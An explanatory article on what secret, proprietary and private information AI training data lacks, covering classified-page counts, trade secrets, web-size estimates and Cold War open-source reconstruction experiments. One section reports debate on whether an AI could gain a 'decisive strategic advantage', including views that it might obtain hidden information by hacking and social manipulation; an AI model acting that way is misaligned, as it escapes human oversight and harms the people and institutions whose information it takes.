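# Secret, proprietary and private information missing from AI training data

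## What public training text leaves out

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their information from text that anyone could in principle read. This text is enough to teach a model how a nuclear submarine works, because many textbooks, encyclopedias and naval histories explain how the reactor makes steam, how the ballast tanks flood and empty, and why a slow submarine is harder to hear than a fast one. These sources don't include the current position of a particular missile submarine, which changes from day to day and is known only to a few people with strong reasons to keep it secret.

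Hidden plans, positions, formulas and prices decide many contests between companies and between states. How much of this information an AI system would lack depends on how such systems take in information, why a given fact is missing, and whether a clever outsider could work it out.

### How a model takes in information

A model's training corpus is the text and other data from which it learns its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. During training, software has the model predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of text, then adjusts the parameters to make the prediction slightly better. After trillions of tokens, the parameters hold a compressed version of the corpus with much of the detail lost. Models generally retain facts that thousands of pages repeat but often lose those that appeared only once, though they do sometimes reproduce rare passages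 word for word.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers its current flagship model, puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens. It lists Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages), other public datasets, pages gathered by OpenAI's own crawler (a program that visits and copies web pages), and synthetic text written by other models. OpenAI did not design its crawler to get around paywalls or open password-protected pages, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the same approach.

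Much of the information absent from public training text is missing because it is behind a login. This includes the contents of a company's file server, a defence ministry's network and a person's inbox.

Still, some of the corpus is private. OpenAI acknowledges using non-public datasets from third parties, but describes them only as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts" and enters "N/A" where the form asks for their names. It also hired experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. Anthropic also uses licensed and private datasets, text from physical documents it acquired, and data from its employees' use of internal models. It is therefore only approximately true that models learn from public text. Outsiders cannot judge from the summaries how accurate this is, because the companies write them about themselves and in very general terms.

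Information can enter a model through fine-tuning as well as through training on a giant corpus. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data. For example, an insurer might fine-tune a model on twenty years of its own claims files. This changes the parameters only in the insurer's copy.

Context is the material a model receives while it is working, such as the user's question, an attached contract or the earlier part of a conversation. The model can use all of it immediately, without any change to its parameters, but the material is gone when the session ends unless other software has saved it. Retrieval fills the context automatically. A program searches a document store or the web and gives the model the passages that look relevant, along with the question.

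The way a secret reaches a model affects who else might see it and how soon the model can use it. Suppose a shipbuilder has decided to bid 410 million dollars for a ferry contract. If that figure got into the training corpus of a widely sold model, the model might reveal it to any user, including the rival yard. The shipbuilder could not withdraw it, since nobody can identify the parameters that store it. Training and testing a model also takes months, so the tender would probably have closed before the model could use the figure. If an employee instead pastes the figure into a session, the model can work with it within seconds, and it does not appear in the rival's sessions. With retrieval, the access rules on the shipbuilder's document store determine which people, and which software acting for them, can get the figure.

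The gaps in a model's training data are a poor guide to what a working system lacks. A model with no secrets in its parameters can still work with secrets that someone supplies in its context, but it is limited to the secrets that person has.

### What is missing, and why

Trade secrets are the most familiar gap. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A common example is the formula for Coca-Cola, which Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (1993), a handbook on government secrecy, mentions. Manufacturing processes make up more of the category. A patent gives legal protection but requires publication, so a firm that relies on secrecy has usually decided to keep the information out of the kind of document that a crawler collects.

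Internal company data is a much wider category that includes budgets, sales figures, customer lists, meeting notes, source code, test results, and the email threads in which people work out what to do. Little of it would count as a trade secret in the older legal sense. Quist's chapter *Subjective and Objective Secrets* quotes a 1939 restatement of American law that expressly excluded "single or ephemeral events" such as the amount of a sealed bid, an employee's salary or the launch date of a new model. Newer statutes are less strict. Yet even under the older definition, a competitor might well find next month's bid more useful than a ten-year-old process manual. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the general point in 1945 that much economically useful knowledge consists of facts about particular times and places, scattered among many people.

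Some internal company data does reach AI developers. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, citing Forbes, reports that startups that are closing down have sold their emails and workplace chat logs as training data, sometimes for six-figure sums. Buyers want these records because they show how office work is actually done, which books and web pages seldom show. A model can learn from them how employees argue about pricing, but because they come from companies that have shut down, they don't contain the prices that an active competitor will set next quarter.

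Classified information is information whose disclosure a government restricts by law for national security reasons. The American executive order on classification, reprinted in the casebook chapter *Government Control of Technical Information*, allows it only when the information falls under a listed subject, such as military plans, weapons systems, intelligence sources or cryptology, and officials could reasonably expect disclosure to cause identifiable damage. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) quotes the Defense Department's instructions to its classifiers, which set the level by the expected damage: "damage" makes a document Confidential, "serious damage" makes it Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" makes it Top Secret. Galison, a historian of physics at Harvard, estimates that the classified holdings of the United States are several times larger than its open libraries. Declassification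 and leaks put some of this material on the public web, usually years later, so a training corpus may contain many old secrets but hardly any current ones.

Private communications are the messages, calls, letters and conversations of individuals. They overlap with the other categories, since a minister's text message may be both private and classified, but they are missing for a different reason. People do not publish what they say to one another, even when nobody has marked it secret or put a price on it. Private communications can also enter training data through chatbots. OpenAI may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations, depending on their settings and opt-outs, and filters its data to reduce personal information. Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions where users have allowed it or have sent in feedback. Someone who confides in a chatbot may therefore contribute to a later model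 without having thought of the conversation as publication.

Events after the training cutoff, the date after which a model's corpus contains little or nothing, make up a fifth gap, which is unrelated to secrecy. An election result can be widely reported and still be absent from a model that finished training the week before. The published summaries show that this gap already exists when a model is released, and it grows every day afterwards. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra on the European market on 3 September 2026, and the newest data in its corpus dates from no later than 6 August, four weeks earlier. Its collection of crawled web pages had stopped in May. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) shows a longer delay, with crawling up to December 2025, some other data up to February 2026, and release on 23 April.

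Retrieval works fairly well for information too recent to be in the training data. A model that can search the web can find yesterday's election result, which is public, but not the shipbuilder's confidential bid. When a model fails to answer a question about the present, it helps to check whether the answer is new or hidden, because the two failures look alike and web search fixes only the first.

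All five gaps concern information that is, or could be, recorded. Tacit knowledge, by contrast, is skill or know-how that its holders have not put into words, such as how a welder judges a seam by its colour or how an experienced team gets an unreliable process to run. No file contains it, so permission to read every file would not supply it. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American atomic bomb project, stressed its importance to a congressional committee in October 1945. According to Quist, Groves divided the secrets of the bomb into established science, which was not secret; the solutions to "hundreds and hundreds of problems" of purifying and handling materials; and "the ingenuity and the skill of the American worker and the American management". He thought the last was the biggest field and that no other nation would acquire it quickly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.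 Groves may have been right that documents do not convey this kind of skill, but he was too confident that other countries could not develop their own.

### Objective and subjective secrets

The categories above sort information by who holds it and why it is missing, but not by whether an outsider could work it out unaided. For that, classification officers distinguish between subjective and objective secrets. Galison takes this distinction from Quist, who traces it to a 1945 article by the physicist L. N. Ridenour. A subjective secret is a hidden fact that depends on somebody's choice or situation, while an objective secret is one of nature or technique.

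Ridenour distinguished two senses of "secret" for a Senate committee in 1946. If he thinks of a number and keeps it secret, his listeners cannot find it out unless he tells them. If he keeps secret the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount needed for a bomb, they can still measure it themselves, and he has only refused to help them.

Quist lists five properties of each kind, and Galison repeats them almost unchanged:

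| | Subjective secret | Objective secret |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Compact: a few words are enough | Diffuse: usually takes long reports to convey |
| Who can understand it | Nearly anyone | Mostly people with technical training |
| Whether outsiders can find it independently | No, because it is arbitrary | Yes, if they ask the right question and do the work |
| Whether it changes | The holder can alter it almost to the last moment | A fact of nature has one value for good |
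| How long it stays secret | Briefly, since the event itself gives it away | Often for years, if discovery takes much effort |

Galison's examples of subjective secrets are that two of the Abrams tanks are disabled, and that the 101st Airborne Division will make its first drop at first light. A private could understand either one and pass it on in five seconds. The drop is no longer secret by noon, because the paratroopers have landed and the enemy knows. Galison's examples of objective secrets are the number of neutrons that a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, and the method of preparing equipment to withstand uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive compound used in enrichment.

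Quist saw that the hexafluoride example is slightly awkward, because a method is not a law of nature. Several methods may work, and engineers can improve all of them. Ridenour had therefore separated "technical" information from "scientific" information. Quist classes both as objective secrets because they are alike in ways that matter for secrecy. Both take many pages to convey and an expert to understand, and a competent rival can reach the same result independently.

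Outsiders can discover an objective secret for themselves, but doing so may be hard. Before the United States entered the Second World War, nuclear physicists there agreed to stop publishing on fission. Galison credits that silence with keeping German scientists on heavy water to slow neutrons throughout the war, when graphite would have worked far better. The Germans could have learned this from their own experiments at any time. Keeping such a secret gives its holder a lead, and in a war a lead of three years may be enough.

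Objective secrets also become public piece by piece. Between 1946 and 1952, American officials released the details of electromagnetic separation, one way of enriching uranium, in four steps: the basic physics of electrical discharges, some of the circuitry, the theory of the process, and finally the engineering designs of single units. By the end, according to Galison, the main secret left was that the documents described the plant at Oak Ridge. The government kept even the price of highly enriched uranium classified until 1955, presumably because a chemist could have inferred something about how it was made from the figure of about 25,000 dollars a kilogram. Small published facts can together reveal a secret, and the people who guard secrets have long acted on that assumption.

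The five gaps differ in their mix of objective and subjective secrets. Trade secrets are mostly objective, because a rival laboratory could discover the same recipe on its own. The secrets in internal company data and private messages are largely subjective, such as what the board decided or what a negotiator will settle for. Classified files contain many of both. The shape of the submarine's quiet propeller is an objective secret, and the submarine's position is a subjective one. With more knowledge of physics and a test tank, an outsider could get closer to working out the propeller's shape.

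Reasoning alone seems unable to recover an arbitrary choice when the decision has left no trace. Quist goes further and holds that an adversary can learn a well-guarded subjective secret only through espionage or an unauthorised disclosure. Taken strictly, this is too strong, because an invasion fleet has to assemble somewhere, and people on the shore can count its ships.

### Decisive strategic advantage

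The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems that far exceed human abilities. He defines it as a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The holder might be a state, a company or an AI system.

A decisive strategic advantage requires much more than being rich, dangerous or militarily superior. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that it depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also says that domination may take more than the power to destroy, because a ruler would have to be safe from later attacks. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more strictly as "having effective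 countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents". Under that definition, information matters a great deal, because it is hard to prepare a countermeasure to a weapon one has never heard of.

Bostrom's phrase "and other advantages" can also include things that are not technology. Katja Grace (2014) opened the chapter to discussion in an online reading group with *Superintelligence 7*. One participant offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a historical example, in which a few hundred men overthrew states of millions. Others replied that epidemics had caused many of the deaths and that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards. Germs and allies would both count as advantages under Bostrom's wording, as would knowing the other side's plans.

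People disagree about whether missing information would keep an AI system from such a position. Some expect a sufficiently capable system to infer what it needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that a superintelligence could learn far more from very little evidence than humans imagine. Others think that lack of access would stop it. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) argues that good prediction depends on data, and that a system cannot get data by improving its own algorithms because it has to interact with the thing it wants to know about. Still others expect the system to gain access, either because organisations will hand over their files to make it more useful or because it will take what it wants by hacking and social manipulation, two of the abilities that Bostrom counts among the "cognitive superpowers" of a superintelligence.

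## How large the unpublished record is

How much an AI system misses by learning mainly from public text depends partly on how much text is not public. Nobody can count the non-public text directly, so researchers estimate it from things they can count, such as how often officials mark a document secret or how many emails people send in a day. The estimates are rough and use different units, but a few conversions make them comparable.

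### Counting classified pages

Galison based his estimate on American government statistics. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification and is part of the National Archives, used to ask agencies each year how many classification decisions they had made. For 2001 they reported about 33 million. Only 260,678 of these were original decisions, in which one of about 4,000 authorised officials declares new information secret. The rest were derivative decisions, in which someone writes a document that draws on classified information and gives the document the same marking.

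Galison assumed 10 pages per decision, a figure from a 1996 Department of Energy study. A government commission had estimated 3 pages per document two years earlier, so using 10 more than triples the result. His assumption gives 330 million new classified pages in 2001, or about 250 million after subtracting declassified pages. Harvard's libraries added about 220,000 volumes that year, roughly 60 million pages. Galison treats Harvard's intake as typical of the world's largest libraries and concludes that the classified record was growing about five times as fast as the open one.

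He multiplied 330 million pages a year by 25 years and estimated a total of about 8 billion pages since 1978. The Library of Congress holds about 7.5 billion pages.

Galison concludes that the classified world is "on the order of five to ten times larger" than the open literature in libraries, whether one compares acquisitions, holdings or people. Acquisitions fit that range, at about five to one. So do people, since four million Americans held security clearances and only 500,000 were college professors. But the holdings are almost equal, and the 8 billion classified pages include everything that officials later declassified. Net of declassification, 250 million pages a year would come to about 6.3 billion over 25 years, which is fewer than the Library of Congress holds.

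Galison also tried to check the total against spending. The government spent $5.5 billion on protecting classified documents in 2001, and the Department of Energy spent about 30 cents per document per year. He takes this to imply about 7.5 billion pages. But dividing $5.5 billion by 30 cents gives about 18 billion documents, or 180 billion pages at his own rate of 10 pages each, so the check does not support the 8 billion figure.

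Galison's estimate also depends on treating 2001 as a typical year. ISOO's *FY 1988 Report to the President* gives 10.4 million decisions, and the 1998 edition of its *Report to the President* gives 7.3 million. The count had fallen back to 15.6 million in ISOO's *Report to the President 2004*. If agencies had averaged 15 million decisions a year over Galison's 25 years, the total would be 3.75 billion pages. This is close to his lower figure of 4 billion, which assumes that the yearly number rose steadily from zero.

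The total grew in later years. *State Secrecy, Archival Negligence, and the End of History* (Connelly, 2018) cites ISOO figures showing that classification decisions rose from about 23 million in 2008 to over 95 million in 2012, or three every second, then settled at around 55 million a year. Agencies made more than 630 million decisions between 2007 and 2016. At 10 pages each, that would come to 6.3 billion pages.

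By then, however, 10 pages per decision was a doubtful multiplier, because a single decision might concern a one-line email, a set of slides or a video. The government also had a poor knowledge of its own files. In 1995 the National Research Council estimated that the Department of Energy held 280 million classified pages, ten times the estimate of a few years before. Galison mentions suspicions that the national total is as high as a trillion pages, though he thinks that may be too many. For ordinary documents, the evidence seems to support at most a few billion to a few tens of billions of pages.

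### Counting public text

AI researchers have counted public text more carefully, because they want to know when they will run out of it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024), a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated three overlapping stocks of text on the web.

Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that many developers start from when building training data, contains about 130 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% interval of 100 to 260 trillion.

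The indexed web is everything that a search engine can list. It includes most of Common Crawl and holds about 510 trillion tokens, with an interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The researchers estimated that Google's index contains 250 billion pages. They found from Common Crawl that an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token takes about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. The published figure of 510 trillion is higher because it comes from a simulation that draws each input from its range of plausible values. Most of the uncertainty comes from the size of Google's index, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages.

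They estimated the amount of text on the whole web from the number of internet users rather than the number of pages. Using statistics from large online platforms, they estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They scaled this amount to the number of internet users in each year and added the years together, which gave 3,100 trillion tokens, with an interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion. The total includes the deep web, pages that search engines do not list, so a developer's crawler could not reach all of it.

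Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model noticeably worse. But a model can learn from the same text several times. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) allow for both in *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the updated paper, and estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens.

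These figures are two years old, but their age is a minor problem. The researchers assumed that text on the indexed web grows by at most 10% a year. At that rate, 510 trillion tokens in 2024 would grow to about 620 trillion in 2026, well inside the original interval.

### Counting private email and messages

Epoch's researchers left out private messages. They thought developers were unlikely to train on them at scale, because of legal obstacles and because the messages are split between competing platforms. Educating Silicon, a blog that tried in 2024 to estimate the amount of text in the world, included private messages.

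The email estimate starts with a widely repeated figure of about 350 billion emails a day. After removing spam and the extra copies sent to multiple recipients, the blog's author was left with 11 billion different emails a day. He assumed 50 words per email, which roughly matches his own inbox and the published emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. He also guessed that the average user keeps five years of email. The result is about 900 trillion words, or 1,200 trillion tokens.

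For instant messages, he added up the volumes of WhatsApp, WeChat, iMessage and similar services and assumed that people send about 100 billion messages a day. One study found that the average WhatsApp message has 5.85 words. If companies store three-quarters of the messages for three years, the total is just under 500 trillion words, or 650 trillion tokens.

Several of these inputs are guesses. The author could not find an original source for the figure of 350 billion emails and openly doubts it. The email total also assumes that people keep five years of email, and it would halve if they kept two and a half. The estimates are good enough to show that private correspondence runs to hundreds or thousands of trillions of tokens, but not to rank it confidently against the web. Email and messages together are 3.6 times Epoch's figure for the indexed web, but about 60% of its figure for the whole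 web.

The same author estimated that programmers have written between 10 and 30 trillion tokens of code, of which less than 1 trillion is public. Most of the rest is private, and some is lost. He also noted that people speak about 115 trillion words a day, far more than they write, and that nobody records more than about 1% of what they communicate. A decision made in a corridor conversation may therefore be missing from the company's own files as well as from the training data.

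Some public documents are expensive to collect. American federal courts charge 10 cents a page for access to their filings, and Educating Silicon calculated that a full copy, about 2.7 trillion tokens, would cost around a billion dollars.

### Why the classified record looks both vast and small

A page of ordinary text has perhaps 500 tokens, so Galison's 8 billion classified pages would be about 4 trillion tokens. That is less than 1% of the indexed web, or about 3% if the web's size is at the bottom of Epoch's interval.

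Assuming 500 tokens a page seems reasonable. It puts the Library of Congress at 3.75 trillion tokens, while Educating Silicon estimated 4.7 trillion from the number of printed books and the average number of words in each.

| Body of text | Trillions of tokens | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Library of Congress | 3.75 | Galison's 7.5 billion pages, at 500 tokens each |
| US classified pages since 1978 | 4 | Galison's 8 billion pages, at 500 tokens each |
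| Common Crawl | 130 | Villalobos and colleagues, from the archive |
| Indexed web | 510 | Villalobos and colleagues, from the size of Google's index |
| Stored instant messages | 650 | Educating Silicon, from messages sent per day |
| Stored email | 1,200 | Educating Silicon, from emails sent per day |
| Whole web | 3,100 | Villalobos and colleagues, from the number of internet users |

The classified record looks enormous in Galison's essay because he compares it with a library. Libraries are selective, since a book usually takes months or years to write, and then an editor has to accept it and a librarian has to buy it. Government files collect whatever officials write each day, including drafts, routine reports and correspondence. The web collects everyday writing too, but from billions of people, so one government's files look small beside it.

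The web is also much larger than a training corpus. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the largest training datasets in 2024 typically held around 10 trillion tokens. Adding 4 trillion tokens of classified documents, had that been allowed, would have enlarged one of them by about 40 percent.

This conversion covers only written documents. According to Connelly, a government advisory board found in 2012 that a single intelligence agency was producing a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of classified data every eighteen months. If all of it were plain text, that would be 250 trillion tokens, or about half of the indexed web. Connelly thinks most intelligence records are probably non-text data such as satellite data and intercepted communications, so the comparison with text does not hold. Counting images and video would also increase the public total. Epoch's researchers estimated that the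 web's video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens. Still, a claim that secret information is under 1% of public information would be wrong if it included everything that sensors collect. The estimate also covers only the American government.

### Whether volume measures value

The number of secret pages probably overstates the amount of distinct information they contain, because a fact that one official classifies can reappear in thousands of later memos. Each of those memos counts as a new "derivative" classification decision. In 2001 there were about 126 derivative decisions for every original one. By 2016, according to the National Archives, there were 55.2 million derivative decisions and 39,240 original ones, or about 1,400 to one. Over that period, the number of new secrets fell sharply while the number of classified documents rose.

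The ratio overstates the repetition somewhat, because an original decision may cover an entire weapons programme and a derivative document may contain new analysis that an adversary would want to read. But much of the volume is trivial. ISOO inspected one agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents and found that most were replies to emails or forwarded copies (*Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States*, 2025).

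Web text also contains many duplicates. According to Educating Silicon, removing all duplicates from FineWeb, a popular set of English web text for training, would shrink it from 15 trillion tokens to 3 or 4 trillion. Duplication is therefore a reason to distrust the size estimates for both the web and the unpublished record.

Overclassification, the practice of marking information secret when its release would do little or no harm, is another reason the volume of secret records is a poor guide to their value. In 1956 a Defense Department committee complained that overclassification had "reached serious proportions". In 1997 a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan found, in Connelly's summary, that it persists because classifying information is safe and easy for officials, while trying to reduce secrecy is complicated and risky.

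Old secrets accumulate for similar reasons. Craig (2013) reports in *The Ghost Files* that by the end of George W. Bush's presidency, the government was holding about 400 million classified pages that were more than thirty years old. Steven Aftergood, who then ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told Craig that very few of those pages could have met the standard for staying secret so long. The Public Interest Declassification Board still calls overclassification "chronic" in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) and says it slows the exchange of intelligence.

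Nobody knows what share of classified material is overclassified. The best numbers come from an appeals panel that reviews agencies' refusals to release documents. Between 1996 and 2015 it upheld about a quarter of the refusals (605) and released the other 1,802 documents in whole or in part. For a more recent period, Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) reports that only 7% of decisions were upheld in full. These are not random samples, because people appeal when they expect to win. Also, releasing a single paragraph counts against the agency even if the panel agrees that the rest of the document should remain secret.

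Better statistics are unlikely to settle the matter soon, because the government has stopped publishing the most basic ones. *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics* (Bradley, 2018) suspended the forms on which agencies had reported their classification decisions and costs. Bradley was then the director of ISOO, which had concluded that its methods needed modernising. The statistics in ISOO's August 2025 report include the number of officials with authority to make original decisions (1,661) and of staff who work on declassification (equivalent to 1,384 full-time employees), but not the number of classification decisions or pages, so Galison could not use them to repeat his calculation.

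ISOO distrusts even some of the numbers it does collect. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security-clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the office cannot tell whether spending really changed that much or agencies changed their accounting. During its 2024 inspections, it also reviewed 161 classified documents and found errors in 34% of them. The most common error was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. This is evidence of careless marking rather than of classifying information that should be public.

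The Federation of American Scientists (2018) compared the old counts to stock market averages, which do not measure the health of the whole economy. The number of decisions could rise because the government had more to hide, or just because its staff were sending more email.

A small amount of text can also be very valuable. Subjective secrets, such as a date or a price, usually fit into one sentence. Educating Silicon did not try to estimate the volume of corporate memos and private documents, because it is small compared with email and would barely change the total. That is sensible when estimating the world's text, but a company is likely to keep its plans, test results and manufacturing instructions in those documents. A few of them would probably be worth more to a rival than millions of pages of ordinary office email.

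### What companies keep secret

Surveys of companies indicate more directly how much unpublished knowledge is worth to its owners. In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh (2000) analysed 1994 survey responses from nearly 1,500 research laboratories in American manufacturing. Managers reported that secrecy had been effective in protecting about half of their new products, and patents about a third. For new manufacturing processes, they reported about half for secrecy and less than a quarter for patents.

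The gap is larger for processes than for products because a competitor can buy a product and take it apart, while a process stays inside the factory. The owner of a process patent may also never find out that competitors are copying the process.

Later surveys in Europe and the United States have also generally found that more firms rely on secrecy than on patents, with exceptions such as drug companies, which value patents highly. The surveys measure managers' opinions and count innovations without weighting them by value, so they cannot show that secret inventions are worth more than patented ones. In the 1994 survey, managers rated getting to market first about as highly as secrecy for new products, so a product's secret might have lost much of its value if an AI system learned it only after the launch. The surveys do show that a model trained on every patent in the world would still lack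 a large part of what manufacturers believe protects them from competitors.

According to a popular statistic, only about 1% of enterprise data, the data that companies hold, is in AI models. The claim appears to come from IBM, whose executives have used it since 2024 while promoting tools that adapt models to a company's own data. People usually repeat it without defining enterprise data or saying how much of it exists.

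If the 1% figure refers to training, it is probably too high. Suppose that a tenth of the world's stored email is business email, which would be about 120 trillion tokens on Educating Silicon's estimate. A model would need to train on 1.2 trillion of those tokens to reach 1%. That would be more than a tenth of a 10-trillion-token corpus, and the descriptions that OpenAI and Anthropic have published give no sign that they have nearly that much corporate email. Including databases and machine logs would lower the share further. Including the manuals, websites and open-source code that companies publish would raise it, but none of that is secret.

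The statistic also excludes files that a model accesses through retrieval, so it does not measure how much company data AI systems can use.

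## What outsiders reconstructed from open sources

A fact that is missing from public text can still leave traces there. A government that hides the number of its bombs may publish reports on the factories that make them. A person who writes online under a false name may mention a home town, a profession and a favourite film. If an AI system can put such traces together, it could work out facts that appear nowhere in its training corpus.

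Experiments give some idea of how much outsiders can reconstruct from open sources. During the Cold War, the American government ran two tests in which people without access to secrets tried to work them out. Researchers have run similar tests on language models since 2023.

### Yale's estimate of American forces

In 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which wrote assessments of foreign powers, was struggling to get military intelligence officers to discuss what the Soviet Union intended to do. Under an old service doctrine, they were supposed to describe the enemy's forces and leave judgments about his intentions to the commander. The Kremlin's plans presumably depended on its view of American strength, so William Langer, the office's director, asked for an imitation of the Soviet estimate of American forces and a companion study of how the Soviets saw American intentions. People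 outside the agency would write both without classified material, which would also show how much the Soviets could learn with little effort. In *The Yale Report*, Sherman Kent, a former Yale historian who later directed the office, gives an insider's account of what followed.

William Dunham of Yale's history department recruited 15 people from history and six other departments, including classics and biology. Only a few had worked in intelligence. Between late June and 1 September they spent 99 person-weeks reading unclassified printed material and wrote 627 pages. They gave the locations of 251 army units, from an infantry division in Darmstadt to a signal unit on Okinawa. They listed the Navy's major ships by class and name, and wrote 222 pages on the Air Force. They also correctly identified Heavy Attack Wing 1 as the first naval unit able to deliver an atomic weapon, a fact the Navy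 had classified as secret.

Neither of the famous accuracy figures for this report came from a measurement. At a party, Kent told the CIA's director, General Walter Bedell Smith, that the study was about 90 percent correct, a guess based on a quick look at the conclusions. On 4 October President Truman told reporters that "95 percent of our secret information has been revealed by newspapers and slick magazines". Kent had guessed how much of what the Yale group wrote was true, which doesn't show how much secret information had got out, because a report can be 90 percent correct and still miss most of the secrets.

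According to Kent, most of the material came from official and semi-official releases, and the press was a much less important source, so Truman was also wrong about where it came from. Senior defence officials regularly told Congress things that their subordinates still treated as secret, and the services' own publicity offices told the public a good deal more. Some of what Yale found was therefore still officially secret even though officials had already disclosed it.

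The estimate of the nuclear stockpile was a better test of inference, because no official had published the number. A Yale physicist with no background in weapons used the government's published history of the bomb project and a few articles to calculate how much nuclear material the United States could have produced since 1945. He put the stockpile at between 600 and 2,400 bombs, with about 1,500 most likely. More than twenty years later, an official who had known the real number told Kent that the estimate was too high and that the error had been avoidable. The physicist had missed two published facts, one in a Canadian report on a Soviet spy ring and one in the Atomic Energy Commission's reports to Congress. The official thought that with those facts and more expertise, the physicist could have got the number almost exactly.

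That may be true, but the official already knew the answer, which made it much easier to see which facts mattered. In 1951 nobody at Yale could tell that 1,500 was wrong or that the Canadian report would have helped.

Langer's office had trouble finding outside specialists to write the companion study of American intentions. Although the specialists had the Yale report to work from, the result was so disappointing that the office filed it without circulating it. Kent does not explain what was wrong with the study, so it is weak evidence. Still, the difference between the two studies makes sense, because thousands of soldiers, relatives and suppliers know where a division is stationed, while the government's next move may be known to only a few people or not yet decided.

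Yale's success also depended on the country it was studying. In 1948 the American and British intelligence services together tried to describe Soviet biological and chemical weapons, and could report only that they knew virtually nothing. Even in America, some subjects were secret. A former senior official told Kent that hardly anything about the American military was properly secret except communications systems, intelligence sources, troop movements, ongoing negotiations, sensitive research and plans. An opponent would want to know most of these before a war.

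### The Nth Country Experiment

The Yale group had mostly collected facts that others had already written down. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, whose Livermore site in California designed nuclear weapons, set a harder task in the 1960s to find out whether a few able physicists could produce a credible weapon design of their own using only unclassified information. Four countries had the bomb in the spring of 1964 and China was about to become the fifth, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). Officials wondered which country would be the "nth" to get it.

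The experiment ran from May 1964 to April 1967. Its participants, D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden, had only recently earned doctorates in physics and had little or no experience in nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

The physicists eventually learned that they had succeeded. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) summarises two articles, based on interviews with them, which report that the device, "if constructed and tested", would have exploded with about the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A State Department notice, which the Archive later quoted, called the design "workable" and said the three had worked only part-time. But nobody built the device, and censors have cut so much from the laboratory's summary report that outsiders cannot check how the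 assessors reached their verdict.

*Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012), a post on a blog about the history of nuclear secrecy, stresses that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the nuclear material, making the parts and assembling them without getting killed. The experiment tested none of those tasks. General Groves had considered much of the bomb's real secret to be that kind of industrial skill.

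The physicists also had an advantage over the first bomb designers, because everyone knew by 1964 that a bomb could work. As Kent points out, the most important secret about the weapon was gone after Hiroshima. The physicists had assessors who knew the right answer, while a country working alone would have had to trust its own calculations or carry out a test.

Within those limits, the experiment is good evidence that outsiders can rediscover an objective secret. Three beginners working part-time produced a design that experts thought credible. But it was a single trial, so it doesn't show how often such a group would fail.

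### Harmless facts that become sensitive together

According to the National Security Archive, the censors' cuts to the Livermore report included the bibliography of unclassified publications that the physicists had read. Anyone could find those publications in a library, but the list was worth protecting because knowing which ones to read would have saved a foreign weapons designer a lot of time.

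The CIA treated the Yale report in much the same way. It held back its stock of copies and gave one to the head of each agency on its advisory committee, although the report drew only on public material. Kent's article about the episode was classified secret, and the agency did not release it until the 1990s.

American classification rules call this "classification by compilation." Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional connection that qualifies for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. For example, an air base might cancel leave while a fuel supplier advertises for temporary drivers and the aviation authority closes some airspace for a weekend. Each announcement is harmless, but together they might reveal an operation. A list of public facts about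 the base would not qualify just because it was long.

Courts have accepted similar reasoning, which lawyers call the mosaic theory. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold details that looked innocuous, because a foreign intelligence service might combine them with others to identify a source. The theory's weakness is that almost any fact could reveal a secret when combined with others, and a judge who does not know those other facts cannot easily tell whether the danger is real or an excuse for withholding information.

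The law also restrains officials more than it does outsiders. Shortly before the United States entered the Second World War, Edmund Heine compiled reports on the American aviation industry for Germany from magazines, catalogues and other material he could lawfully obtain. A federal appeals court reversed his espionage conviction in 1945 because the armed forces had not tried to keep that information secret.

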